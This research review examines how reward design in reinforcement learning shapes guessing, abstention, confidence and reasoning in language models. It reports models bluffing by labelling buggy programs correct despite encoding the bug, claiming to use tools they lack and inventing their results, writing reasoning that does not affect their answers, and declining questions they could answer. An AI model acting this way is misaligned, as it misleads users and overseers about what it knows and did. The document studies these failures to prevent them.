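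In a simple case, training favours correct solutions that were already common, even though the reward treats all correct solutions equally. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. Exact gradient ascent then raises the score of each correct response in proportion to its current probability, so common solutions gain faster than rare ones. If a model starts with 40% on one correct solution, 20% on another and 40% on a wrong one, then by the time its accuracy reaches 99%, the first solution has about 88% of the probability and the second about 11%.

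A model that puts all its probability on one response is not overconfident if that response is always right. To explain confident errors, Ma and colleagues therefore need a further step. They point out that a model's probabilities change gradually as the question changes, whereas the correctness of an answer can change abruptly. The model might therefore assign a probability close to 1 to a wrong answer when a new question resembles a training question. This argument is informal but plausible for token probabilities. It doesn't cover the confidence that a model writes beside its answer, which seems to come from a separate assessment.

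### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

The second proposition from Ma and colleagues is that the direction that most improves accuracy works against the one that most improves calibration. It assumes that the model is overconfident on the question and that its right responses tend to carry more confidence than its wrong ones. Making right responses more likely then raises average confidence, which was already too high.

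The proof compares the two gradients, which are the directions of steepest improvement. Their inner product, a measure of how far they agree, is

−(∂*ℓ*/∂*c*) × Cov(*R*, *φ*).

Here *ℓ* is the calibration loss and *c* is the average confidence. For each response, *R* is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *φ* is its confidence. The derivative is positive if the model is overconfident, and the covariance is positive if correct responses tend to have higher confidence, so the product is negative and the gradients conflict. The gradients don't conflict if the model is underconfident. They also don't conflict if the model states 100% confidence in every answer, because the covariance is then zero.

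The proof also omits a term, because it differentiates only the part of calibration that involves confidence, not the part that involves accuracy. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time, with an average confidence of 95% in its right responses and 85% in its wrong ones. Its overall confidence is 89%, 49 points above its accuracy. If training shifts probability from wrong responses to right ones until accuracy reaches 50%, overall confidence rises to 90%, as the proposition predicts, but the gap shrinks to 40 points.

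The conflict disappears when the missing term is restored and the squared gap is the loss. Shifting probability in this way can't raise average confidence by more than it raises accuracy, so it never widens an overconfident model's gap. The proposition therefore shows that raising accuracy conflicts with lowering confidence when accuracy is treated as a fixed target. That conflict could still cause trouble when a single reward is used to do both through the same parameters. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues built a training method that rewards the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

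Damani and colleagues prove that accuracy and calibration share an optimum when the reward is correctness minus the Brier score. This is compatible with the proposition, even as Ma and colleagues state it, because the theorem identifies the best policy, while the proposition compares directions of improvement at a policy that is still overconfident. The derivative ∂*ℓ*/∂*c* falls to zero as confidence approaches accuracy, so the conflict disappears at the shared optimum. The conflict might slow training, or reduce accuracy in a run that stops early, but it doesn't create a trade-off between the best achievable accuracy and the best achievable calibration.

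Training can also stall before reaching a shared optimum because the reward for improving accuracy shrinks at low confidence. Che and colleagues calculate that, under correctness minus the Brier score, the expected reward rises with accuracy at a rate of 2*c*, where *c* is the stated confidence. The rate is 1.8 at 90% confidence and 0.2 at 10%. A model with no accuracy and no confidence gets no push to increase either. A correctness reward of 1 therefore makes honest effort the best policy but doesn't guarantee that training moves toward it. Che and colleagues recommend a correctness reward above 1, so that the expected reward rises with accuracy at every confidence level.

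### The collapse law

The main result of Che and colleagues, published in August 2026, is a "collapse law" for training that penalises wrong answers and gives abstentions zero. Their analysis includes a KL penalty, a common addition to the objective that charges the model for drifting from its starting version. Suppose the model answers a question with probability *a* and is right with probability *p* when it does. The push toward answering is then

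*a*(1 − *a*) × [*p* − (1 − *p*)*L* − *βd*],

where *β* is the strength of the KL penalty and *d* is the change in the log-odds of answering since training began. The first two terms in the brackets are the expected reward for answering. As the model answers less, *d* becomes negative, and the last term pulls it back toward its starting behaviour.

The factor *a*(1 − *a*) multiplies both the reward and the pull back. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, very little pushes it to start again, even on questions it would get right. In GRPO the push is often exactly zero, because every response in a group of only abstentions gets the same reward. At an answer rate of 0.1%, 99.2% of groups of eight and 77.4% of groups of 256 contain only abstentions.

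The collapse has three conditions:

- Answering every question loses points on average, so the model's average accuracy is below *t*.
- The model itself chooses whether to abstain during training, instead of a program deciding afterwards.
- Questions share the internal signal that controls this choice, and the signal has a limited range, so pressure from hard questions also suppresses answers to easy ones.

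Removing any one of them prevents the collapse in the models analysed. For example, if each question had its own control, training would approach the correct threshold rule.

During a collapse, the average reward rises from below zero toward zero because the model stops answering questions on which it loses points, so the training curve looks like progress. The gap to zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*T*, where *T* is training time. With GRPO's normalisation, it shrinks as 1/*T*² until the model answers about once per group, and as 1/*T* after that. Some training systems discard groups whose responses all get the same reward and sample new ones. This speeds up the collapse per update but doesn't change its expected rate per sampled response. The model can eventually recover by concentrating its few remaining answers on questions it knows, but that may take much longer than a normal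 training run.

Che and colleagues tested the law on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, using short factual questions and a threshold of 82%. In the training mix, 80% of the questions were hard, meaning the model got them right 15% to 35% of the time, and the rest were easy, meaning it got them right at least 90% of the time. On 500 held-out easy questions, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten updates in all three runs. When the researchers forced the model to answer, it still got 94% to 97% right. The median stayed at 1.000 in control runs that removed the reward signal from the hard questions, so that signal had caused the model to stop answering easy questions.

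A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten updates, stayed collapsed for about 6,000 more, and then partly recovered, with an average answer probability of 65% on the easy questions. These runs show that the mechanism operates in real language models, but not how often ordinary training triggers it, because the researchers designed the question mix to meet the first condition. They also made the model choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so an "I don't know" at the end of a chain of reasoning might behave differently.

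The proposed fix is to take abstention out of training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence. Its reward is 2 for a correct answer, minus the Brier score, and it can't avoid that penalty by refusing to answer. After training, a program withholds answers whose confidence is below the threshold. With the smaller model and the same questions, coverage (the share of answers that clear the threshold) rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The confidence came from a simple classifier that read the model's internal activity, so the experiment doesn't show that the fix works when a model states its confidence in words.

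Other researchers have rewarded abstention without producing models that refuse everything. Che and colleagues discuss two examples, TruthRL and TIAR. Both use a penalty of 1, which puts the threshold at 50%, so normalisation doesn't shift it. Curation or retrieved documents may also have made their training questions easy enough that always answering didn't lose points. That would remove the first condition, but Che and colleagues only suggest this as a plausible explanation and did not measure it. They add that a rising average reward is no evidence against collapse, though this doesn't explain why some models continue to answer.

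### Honesty as a race

The collapse law compares average accuracy with a threshold, but accuracy can improve during training. Bottman and Oblomkov (November 2026) study what happens when a model's ability and its incentive to bluff change together.

In the main example, a model reads a computer program and labels it CORRECT or BUGGY. A BUGGY label must come with a counterexample, an input on which the program fails, and earns a reward of *r* if a checker confirms the counterexample. A CORRECT label earns a reward of *b* without any check, because tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. A model can therefore bluff by labeling a buggy program CORRECT, and it will always earn *b*.

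If the model's counterexamples work with probability *p*, an honest attempt earns *pr* on average. In any group that contains both responses, GRPO should favour the attempt if *pr*/*b* is above 1 and the bluff if it is below 1. One of the code models started with *p* = 0.735, so with *b* at 0.3, *r* had to exceed about 0.41.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven combinations of model and task, using models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. The tasks were code review, school mathematics and logic puzzles about whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed. Most runs with a ratio well below 1 collapsed, but some just below 1 did not.

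To find out why, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest attempts at random, at the model's initial success rate. Both gave the same average reward at first, but only the checker's average reward rose as the model improved. On one logic task with a ratio of 0.95, honesty in all four checker runs fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four lottery runs, it ended at 1% or less. With the checker, the success rate rose from 77% to about 87%, which raised the ratio above 1.

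The race in the paper's title is between honest attempts getting better and bluffs replacing them. Honesty survives only if the ratio passes 1 before the honest attempts disappear. At a starting ratio of 0.80, bluffing took over every time. For a harder logic task with a starting ratio of 0.92, the researchers predicted in advance that honesty would have a 4% to 13% chance of surviving in each of three runs with the checker, and that every lottery run would collapse. Honesty survived in none of the three, and all the lottery runs collapsed.

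The simple threshold ignores correct programs, on which CORRECT is the right label. Updates on those programs also make CORRECT more likely on buggy ones. The full condition for an update to increase honesty is

*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, with *κ* = *sW*ₒ*c*/(*W*ₜ*b*).

Here *p̃* is the success rate, weighted toward buggy programs on which the model still gives both labels. *W*ₜ and *W*ₒ measure how undecided the model is about buggy and correct programs, and *c* is the average reward it loses by mislabelling a correct one. The coupling *s* measures how strongly updates on correct programs affect the labels the model gives buggy ones. The derivation treats each update as small and replaces the interactions between individual programs with averages.

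For the two code models, 1 + *κ* started at about 2 and fell as the models' judgments of the correct programs settled. Runs with ratios between 1 and 2 should therefore get worse before they improve. At a ratio of 1.25, one model's detection of buggy programs fell from 66% to zero within 30 steps, then climbed to 39% by step 100. When the researchers trained the same model on buggy programs alone, detection reached 92% in ten steps, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program buggy.

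Rewarding honesty too heavily causes a similar problem. According to the theory, when the ratio exceeds about 2.2, the reward for finding bugs also makes the model report bugs that aren't there. At a ratio of 2, the two code models labelled 79% and 78% of correct programs as correct, about as many as before training. At a ratio of 3, those figures fell to 45% and 52%.

Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with a generous ratio and reducing it once the model has improved. On the harder logic task, three runs that followed this schedule ended 78% to 82% honest, compared with 20% to 47% for three runs that used the lower ratio from the start.

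The collapsed models still encoded the information they had stopped reporting, so their failures are better described as bluffing than as ignorance. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activity before training still separated the two kinds of puzzle in the collapsed models, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99.

### Error penalties on school mathematics

The same theory applies to abstention with the roles reversed. "I don't know" now has the guaranteed reward, and collapse means declining questions that the model can answer. Adding *L* to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and makes an abstention worth *L*, a right answer 1 + *L* and a wrong answer 0. The ratio is then *p*(1 + *L*)/*L*, which equals 1 at a critical penalty of

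*L** = *p*/(1 − *p*).

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems. Before training, the model was correct on 70.1% of the problems it answered, so the critical penalty was 2.34. They trained it for 100 steps at each of four penalties, with two runs each at the lowest and highest penalties and one run at each of the other two. They then tested the trained models on 500 held-out problems. The original model had abstained on 2% of these.

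| Penalty as a multiple of *L** | Penalty | Accuracy needed to justify answering | Initial ratio | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 37% | 1.90 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 65% | 1.07 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.93 | 75% | 0.94 | 6% |
| 4 | 9.38 | 90% | 0.78 | at least 99% in both runs |

At four times the critical penalty, the models declined even the problems that the original model had solved in all eight attempts. Their accuracy when they answered had risen to 77% and 80%, still below the 90% they needed, and they stopped answering between steps 40 and 80.

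If accuracy had stayed fixed, the run at 1.25 times the critical penalty should have collapsed. But accuracy on the problems the model answered passed the required 75% within 40 steps, and the model kept answering. Skipping hard problems could also raise this accuracy, but it rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model hardly abstained. The researchers ran no lottery on this task, so the evidence that the model's improvement prevented collapse is less direct than for the logic puzzles.

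A starting ratio below 1 means average accuracy is below *t*, which is also the first condition of the collapse law. Che and colleagues' models started far below their 82% threshold, whereas this run started only five points below its own. Learning can close a small gap before the model stops answering, but probably not a large one.

The models did not learn to choose well which problems to answer under any of these penalties. Below the critical penalty, they still answered most of the problems on which their initial success rate was below *t*. The model trained at 1.25 times the critical penalty was somewhat selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems that the original model had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the others.

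Bottman and Oblomkov subtract the group's average reward in all their runs but don't divide by the standard deviation, so their thresholds may not carry over to standard GRPO. They calculate that the division would lower the threshold on one logic task from 1 to 0.77, but they did not train a model to check. They also cite Bereket and Leskovec, who found that the same division makes models overconfident about chance outcomes.

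## Training experiments: grading only the final answer

In theory, answer-only reward should make models guess more, while their confidence and reasoning could change in any direction. Most experiments test this by comparing a model before and after training. That comparison measures the combined effect of the grading rule and the rest of the training run, including the mix of questions, the algorithm and the practice of reasoning at length.

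### Guessing at impossible problems

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models on contest mathematics and tested them on problems that have no answer. Two of the models were base models, Qwen2.5-7B and the mathematics specialist Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the other two, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, had already been trained to follow instructions. The training set was DeepScaleR, which contains about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem ended with an instruction for the model to write "I don't know" in the answer box if it didn't know the answer, but this reply earned no credit under the standard reward.

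The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average. Under this reward, PPO, like GRPO, should make the model abstain less often on any problem it sometimes solves.

That happened in all four models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues also tested the models on unanswerable contest problems and on unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens live. After training, refusal rates were 1% or less in eight of the twelve combinations of model and test set. The models' average refusal rates were already low before training, between 0 and 20%.

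In one problem, someone writes a set of consecutive positive integers on a blackboard and erases one. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17, and the model has to say which number was erased. In the original problem the integers start at 1, so the answer is 7. Without that condition, several answers are possible. A model with standard training assumed there were 18 integers and answered 37.

### Repairing the damage with unanswerable problems

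To restore refusals, Shi and colleagues had o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, rewrite solvable problems so that they had no answer. It could delete a key condition, make one vague, add an impossible one, ask about something absent from the problem, or delete the question. In one problem, a sponsored run raises $10 for the first kilometre and double for each kilometre after that, but the length of the race has been deleted. In another, Brittany, Alex and Jamy divide 600 marbles among themselves, and the question is how many Johnson has.

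Two of the researchers checked a sample of 300 of o3-mini's rewrites and judged about 87% of them properly unanswerable. Even experts found this hard to judge, and the two reviewers' Cohen's kappa was only 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then replaced 10% of the training problems with rewritten ones, on which "I don't know" earned a reward of 1 and any other answer earned 0. The table compares models given standard training with models trained on this mixture. AMC23 is a set of 40 solvable contest problems.

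| Model | Unanswerable word problems declined | Unanswerable factual questions declined | Accuracy on AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

On four larger sets of solvable problems, accuracy never fell by more than five percentage points. The losses on AMC23 were bigger, but a ten-point drop there amounts to only four problems. The smallest model lost the most on AMC23, but it barely learned to decline word problems, so extra refusals probably don't explain the loss. That model began to decline reliably only when unanswerable problems made up 30% of the training data. Raising the share to 50% reduced some of the larger models' average accuracy on solvable problems, from about 55%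 to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

This repair changed both the mix of questions and what counted as a right answer, so its success doesn't prove that answer-only grading caused the original loss. The standard runs contained no unanswerable problems, and even a rule that penalised errors might not have taught the models to handle them. Wei and colleagues ran a cleaner test for TruthRL, keeping the questions fixed and changing only the reward.

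The new reward also trains the model to recognize unanswerable problems, which is narrower than being honest about uncertainty. Declining is rewarded when the problem is unanswerable, and answering is rewarded when the answer is correct. The model therefore maximizes its expected reward by declining only when the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than its answer is to be correct. If the model knows that a problem is answerable, guessing still has a higher expected reward than declining, however hard the problem is, so the model isn't rewarded for admitting that it can't solve it.

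Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, partly because they refused more factual questions after training on mathematics alone. But all the factual questions in the tests were unanswerable, so a model that refused them all would have scored 100%. The evidence is better for mathematics, where the same models kept answering the solvable problems.

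### Inventing tools

A model that cannot answer a question may also pretend to have looked up the answer. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with 296 software tools, such as a function that finds a restaurant's address. In half of the test, the user asks for a named tool when the model has no tools. In the other half, the model has only an irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A judge model records a hallucination if the response uses or claims to have a missing tool, or gives an answer that only the tool could have supplied. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sometimes hallucinated before any further training. In one case, it claimed to have used the address tool and gave a restaurant's address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

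The researchers trained this model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. As its math accuracy rose, so did its hallucination rate in both halves of the test. They plot the increase but don't give exact rates. GSM8K doesn't involve tools, so the model cannot simply have learned to overuse tools.

Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, attributes the mathematics result to the reward. GSM8K training rewards only a matching number, so on this view the model learns to always produce something and carries the habit over to requests it should decline. This explanation is plausible, but Ravikumar ran no experiment to test it, and other runs by Yin and colleagues complicate it. In those runs, they trained the model on synthetic tasks that require tools, with and without a reasoning step before each tool call. The last two rows of the table show attempts to repair the model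 trained with the reasoning step.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate, no tool | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Same, with a warning in the prompt | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Same, with preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

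The two training runs used the same reward, data and settings, so the reward alone can't account for the difference between 41.4% and 90.2%. Yin and colleagues attribute it mainly to the reasoning step. However, the task reward of the model that reasoned also rose by 0.23 during training, compared with 0.06 for the model that called tools directly. The second model may have hallucinated less partly because training changed it less. Comparing the two at equal task reward would help settle this.

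Some evidence suggests that reasoning can increase hallucination even without extra training. Switching on Qwen3-8B's optional thinking mode raised its hallucination rate from 36.2% to 56.8% when it had an irrelevant tool, but only from 4.1% to 5.4% when it had no tool. The model's parameters were the same in both modes, so a difference in training can't explain the increases, though earlier training could have shaped how the model behaves in thinking mode.

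The damage was fairly specific. The model trained to reason before using tools scored 59.8 on a standard test of instruction-following, down from 62.4, and it got better at using tools that did exist. Yin and colleagues looked for a cause in the model's internal activity. After mathematics training, this activity stayed close to the original on mathematics problems but changed much more on tool requests. After tool training, it changed by similar amounts on both. The internal changes therefore don't consistently explain the hallucinations, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack a full causal account.

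Warning the model in the prompt not to use tools it had not been given made little difference. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, worked better. In the better responses, the model used the tool if it was available and admitted it if the tool was missing. Hallucinations fell sharply but remained more common than before the original training, and the model lost almost half of its gain in task reward. Yin and colleagues describe this trade-off as unavoidable. That conclusion is too strong, because it rests on two fixes, and neither changed the reward during reinforcement learning. As in the standard runs on contest mathematics, the model had never been given a training task on which declining was correct.

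Evidence about invented facts is more divided. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) reports that models trained on outcome rewards made more false statements while reasoning, and offers three reasons. When right answers are rare, updates depend heavily on the few samples that happen to be correct. The model must also keep trying varied responses to find a right one, which introduces errors. And a model that has settled on one wrong answer gets no training signal to change it. But *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, also cites work in which reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning reduced hallucination, while either stage alone tended to increase it. A model's training before RLVR may therefore affect hallucination as much as the reward does.

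### Overconfidence about chance events

A model's confidence also tends to rise when training grades only the final answer. Damani and colleagues found this on HotpotQA. When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its positive calibration error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The training algorithm can also raise confidence.

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) isolated an effect of the training algorithm by using a reward that should produce honest probabilities. Their models predicted the probability of partly random yes-or-no events, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. Unlike answer-only reward, this is a proper scoring rule, so any overconfidence must come from something other than the reward.

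The first experiment used simulated data. Each of 10,000 questions belonged to one of 20 categories, and each category had its own fixed chance of a "yes". The model was just a table of adjustable probabilities for choosing a forecast between 1% and 99%. Under GRPO, it learned to forecast 99% for every category whose true chance was above one half and 1% for every category below. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.239. Removing only GRPO's division by the standard deviation lowered ECE to 0.002. PPO and RLOO, which don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated forecasts.

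The division is a problem because it makes a large loss count the same as a small gain. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and a group of four forecasts contains two of 70% and two of 90%. The honest forecast of 70% has a higher average reward than the forecast of 90% (−0.61 compared with −0.76). The table shows how GRPO would treat the 90% forecasts.

| Outcome | Chance | Advantage of the 90% forecast without division | Advantage with division |
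|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.7 | +0.13 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.3 | −0.55 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.08 | +0.40 |

Without the division, training discourages the overconfident forecast because its occasional losses are much bigger than its frequent gains. The division makes the gains and losses the same size, so training encourages the overconfident forecast because it gains more often than it loses. The same would happen in a group split between 90% and 99%, which is why the forecasts kept moving until they reached the limit.

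The effect also appeared in a real language model. Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict the results of experiments that used CRISPR to reduce the activity of individual genes in human cells. The model had to give the probability that reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a given pattern of activity in other genes. Standard GRPO gave an ECE of 0.292, compared with 0.036 without the division. Accuracy was almost the same (67% and 68%) because it depended only on which side of 50% each forecast fell. AUROC was slightly worse with the division (0.69 versus 0.72).

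The GRPO model's reward on validation data began to fall early in training, which would have warned a developer who tracked it. The researchers evaluated that model at the same late stage as the others to see where its forecasts would settle. The 0.292 therefore comes from a model that was trained past that warning.

Removing the division probably won't fix overconfidence under answer-only reward. When every reward is 0 or 1, the division changes how strongly training reinforces right answers on one question compared with another, but training still reinforces all right answers within a group equally, whatever confidence they express. The division matters more when the reward scores confidence. Bereket and Leskovec calculated a similar bias for the Brier score, though they did not train a model with it. Their calculation also assumes that every forecast in a group is scored against the same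 outcome. A group of answers to a mathematics problem can include both right and wrong ones, so the size of the bias could differ there.

### Whether the reasoning affects the answer

A model can answer correctly and still write reasoning that did not affect its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini et al., 2026) develops two measures to detect this and tracks them during training.

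The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) measures how much the answer depends on the written steps. The researchers take a finished response, cut the reasoning off after the first token and make the model answer immediately. They record the probability of the answer it originally gave, then repeat this after two tokens, three tokens and so on. The score is

CIR = (1/*T*) × Σ JS(*p*ₖ, *p*_T), summed over *k* = 1 to *T*.

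Here *T* is the number of reasoning tokens, *p*ₖ is the probability of the answer after *k* tokens and *p*_T is its probability after all of them. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model gives 24 a probability of 95% before it has listed any divisors of 360, and 97% at the end, its CIR will be close to zero. CIR will also be low if the model finds the answer early and spends most of its response checking it, so a low score doesn't always mean that the reasoning was useless.

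Sufficiency of reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning. The researchers delete the final answer wherever it appears in the reasoning and ask another model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the steps twice, once with the original question and once without. The response scores 1 if both attempts give the same answer and 0 otherwise. The attempt without the question makes the test demanding, since real readers have the question, but reasoning with some steps missing can still score 1.

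Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles and exercises, with rewards based only on the final answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, while SR fell on 17. Tasks that started with low scores rarely improved.

On the matrix puzzles, for example, the model became more accurate while its reasoning shrank to a general plan with no intermediate results. On futoshiki, a number puzzle, it wrote only that the player "needs to solve the Futoshiki puzzle". A Llama model trained on futoshiki ended up copying the words "reasoning process here" from its instructions.

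The researchers then trained models to answer the same tasks without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, these models did about as well as those trained with reasoning, averaging roughly five percentage points higher. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models trained with reasoning were 18 percentage points more accurate. Reasoning therefore seems to have deteriorated mainly on tasks the model could learn to do without it.

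Both measures reliably rose on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 percentage points. SR fell on 63% of the tasks with smaller gains. On the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42.

But high scores don't make reasoning valid. Yu and colleagues present some MATH solutions as clearer and more detailed after training. One of them finds the area of the region where *y* is at least |*x*| and at most 3 − |*x*|. The region is a square with an area of 4.5, but the solution describes it as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, which has the same area. A reader could follow these steps to the right answer, and the model may well have used them, but they describe the wrong shape. Mang and colleagues' work on "miracle steps" concerns this kind of false positive.

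### Evidence that reasoning improves

Other researchers have found that answer-only reward improves reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) uses a measure called CoT-Pass@K, under which a model passes a problem if at least one of its *K* attempts has both a right answer and correct reasoning. RLVR raised this score for every *K* tested, up to 1,024. The result makes sense if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning, because a reward based only on the answer then favours sound reasoning on average.

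This is compatible with the decline on many puzzles. A model may have no reliable shortcut to the answer in mathematics, but it could learn to answer some of the puzzles directly. Also, CoT-Pass@K measures whether the steps are correct, while CIR measures whether they affect the answer. Steps can be correct without affecting the answer, because a model can write them after it has in effect settled on one.

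*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measured how much a model's explanations of its answers help to predict its behaviour, using saved versions of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, from successive stages of training. The explanations became more predictive during the stages after pretraining and were most predictive in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after its final round of RLVR. However, the gains began before RLVR, and the results cover only one model family. By contrast, *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) found that in models that process images as well as text, reasoning often became less faithful as reinforcement learning continued.

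### Repairing the reasoning

Yu and colleagues tested two remedies. For the first, they chose eight tasks on which training had left both CIR and SR near zero. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning from o3-mini's worked solutions, leaving out the final answers, and then ran reinforcement learning with the ordinary answer-only reward.

| Worked solutions used first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
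| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose from about 30% with no worked solutions to 50–63% with the larger sets. Since every run used the same reward, answer-only grading alone can't have made the reasoning collapse. The outcome also depended on whether the model could already write useful steps when reinforcement learning began.

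The other remedy added CIR or SR to the reward. Adding either one generally raised both and left final accuracy about the same. A model might have raised its SR just by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers also scored the reasoning with paraphrases of the question removed, and the gains remained. The extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks the model could hardly do at the start.

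Neither SR nor CIR checks whether a step is true, and some of the resulting solutions contain more detail without making more sense. Under the SR reward, a model added two hexadecimal numbers, got 0x45befea53 and then gave −0xa as the answer. Under the CIR reward, a model asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a short string of ones and zeros alternate filled two lists with unrelated numbers and answered 557.

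Yu and colleagues tried Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that omits the division by the standard deviation, on five tasks, and the reasoning was much the same. Removing that division, which fixed Bereket and Leskovec's forecasts, therefore doesn't seem to restore reasoning that a model has stopped using.

### Small models and short runs

The main experiments on guessing, invented tools, confidence and reasoning used models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family. Size made a difference even within this range. With the same share of unanswerable problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned almost nothing about declining word problems, while the larger models learned a great deal. SR fell on 17 of 40 tasks for Qwen2.5-3B but generally rose for the 7-billion-parameter version.

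The runs were also short. Shi and colleagues trained on about 205,000 solutions (200 steps of 1,024), whereas the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run used about 5.3 million. Longer training could worsen these problems, or it could produce large accuracy gains like those that accompanied better reasoning on ReasoningGym. The training tasks were mostly mathematics, generated puzzles and synthetic tool use, which leaves out most of what people ask models to do.

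Some evidence from larger models also suggests that RLVR encourages guessing. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tested saved versions of the Tulu 3 models and found that they became worse at abstaining after the RLVR stage, with consistent results at 70 billion parameters. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, compared reasoning and instruction-tuned versions of models from six families, with up to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning versions were worse at declining unanswerable questions, even with a prompt warning that information might be missing. They often identified the missing information within about the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway. Tsvilodub and colleagues attribute the difference to reasoning training, but the two versions of a released model can differ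 in their data and algorithms as well as their rewards.

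## Training experiments: partial credit

Answer-only reward gives a program that fails one test in sixteen the same score as an empty file. If every attempt at a problem fails, GRPO has no differences in reward to learn from. Partial credit lets training distinguish a near miss from a complete failure. But it also rewards attempts that the model could tell are wrong, which strengthens the incentive to guess.

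### What earns partial credit

In code training, partial credit is usually the share of unit tests that a program passes. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives 0.25 to a program that passes 4 of 16 tests, reasoning that a model can still learn from partly correct programs. Partial credit also reduces the effect of checker errors. In *X-Coder* (2026), which used automatically labelled tests, an estimated 5% of the expected outputs were wrong. A correct program loses its whole reward to one such error under an all-or-nothing rule, but only a small part of it under a test-share rule.

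In question answering, partial credit usually comes from word overlap, measured by an F1 score. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer). If the reference is "12 May 1764", the wrong answer "3 May 1764" scores 0.67.

For open-ended questions, a judge model awards points for each rubric item that a response meets. Some designers instead let the model being trained give several answers and reward it if any of them is correct.

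### How partial credit changes the threshold

The general formula for the abstention threshold also covers partial credit. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong attempt earns *c* on average and an abstention earns *a*, a model with a chance *p* of being right does better by answering when

*p* > (*a* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

With *a* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.3, the threshold is 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, compared with 50% when wrong attempts earn nothing.

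| Average credit for a wrong attempt (*c*) | Threshold when abstaining earns 0.5 | Abstention reward needed for a 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 44% | 0.55 |
| 0.3 | 29% | 0.65 |
| 0.6 | None: always attempt | 0.80 |

The last row is realistic. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives a program 0.2 for valid syntax, a total of 0.4 if it also runs without an error, and a total of 0.6 if it also prints anything. The remaining 0.4 depends on the tests. A program that prints "0" and stops therefore earns at least 0.6.

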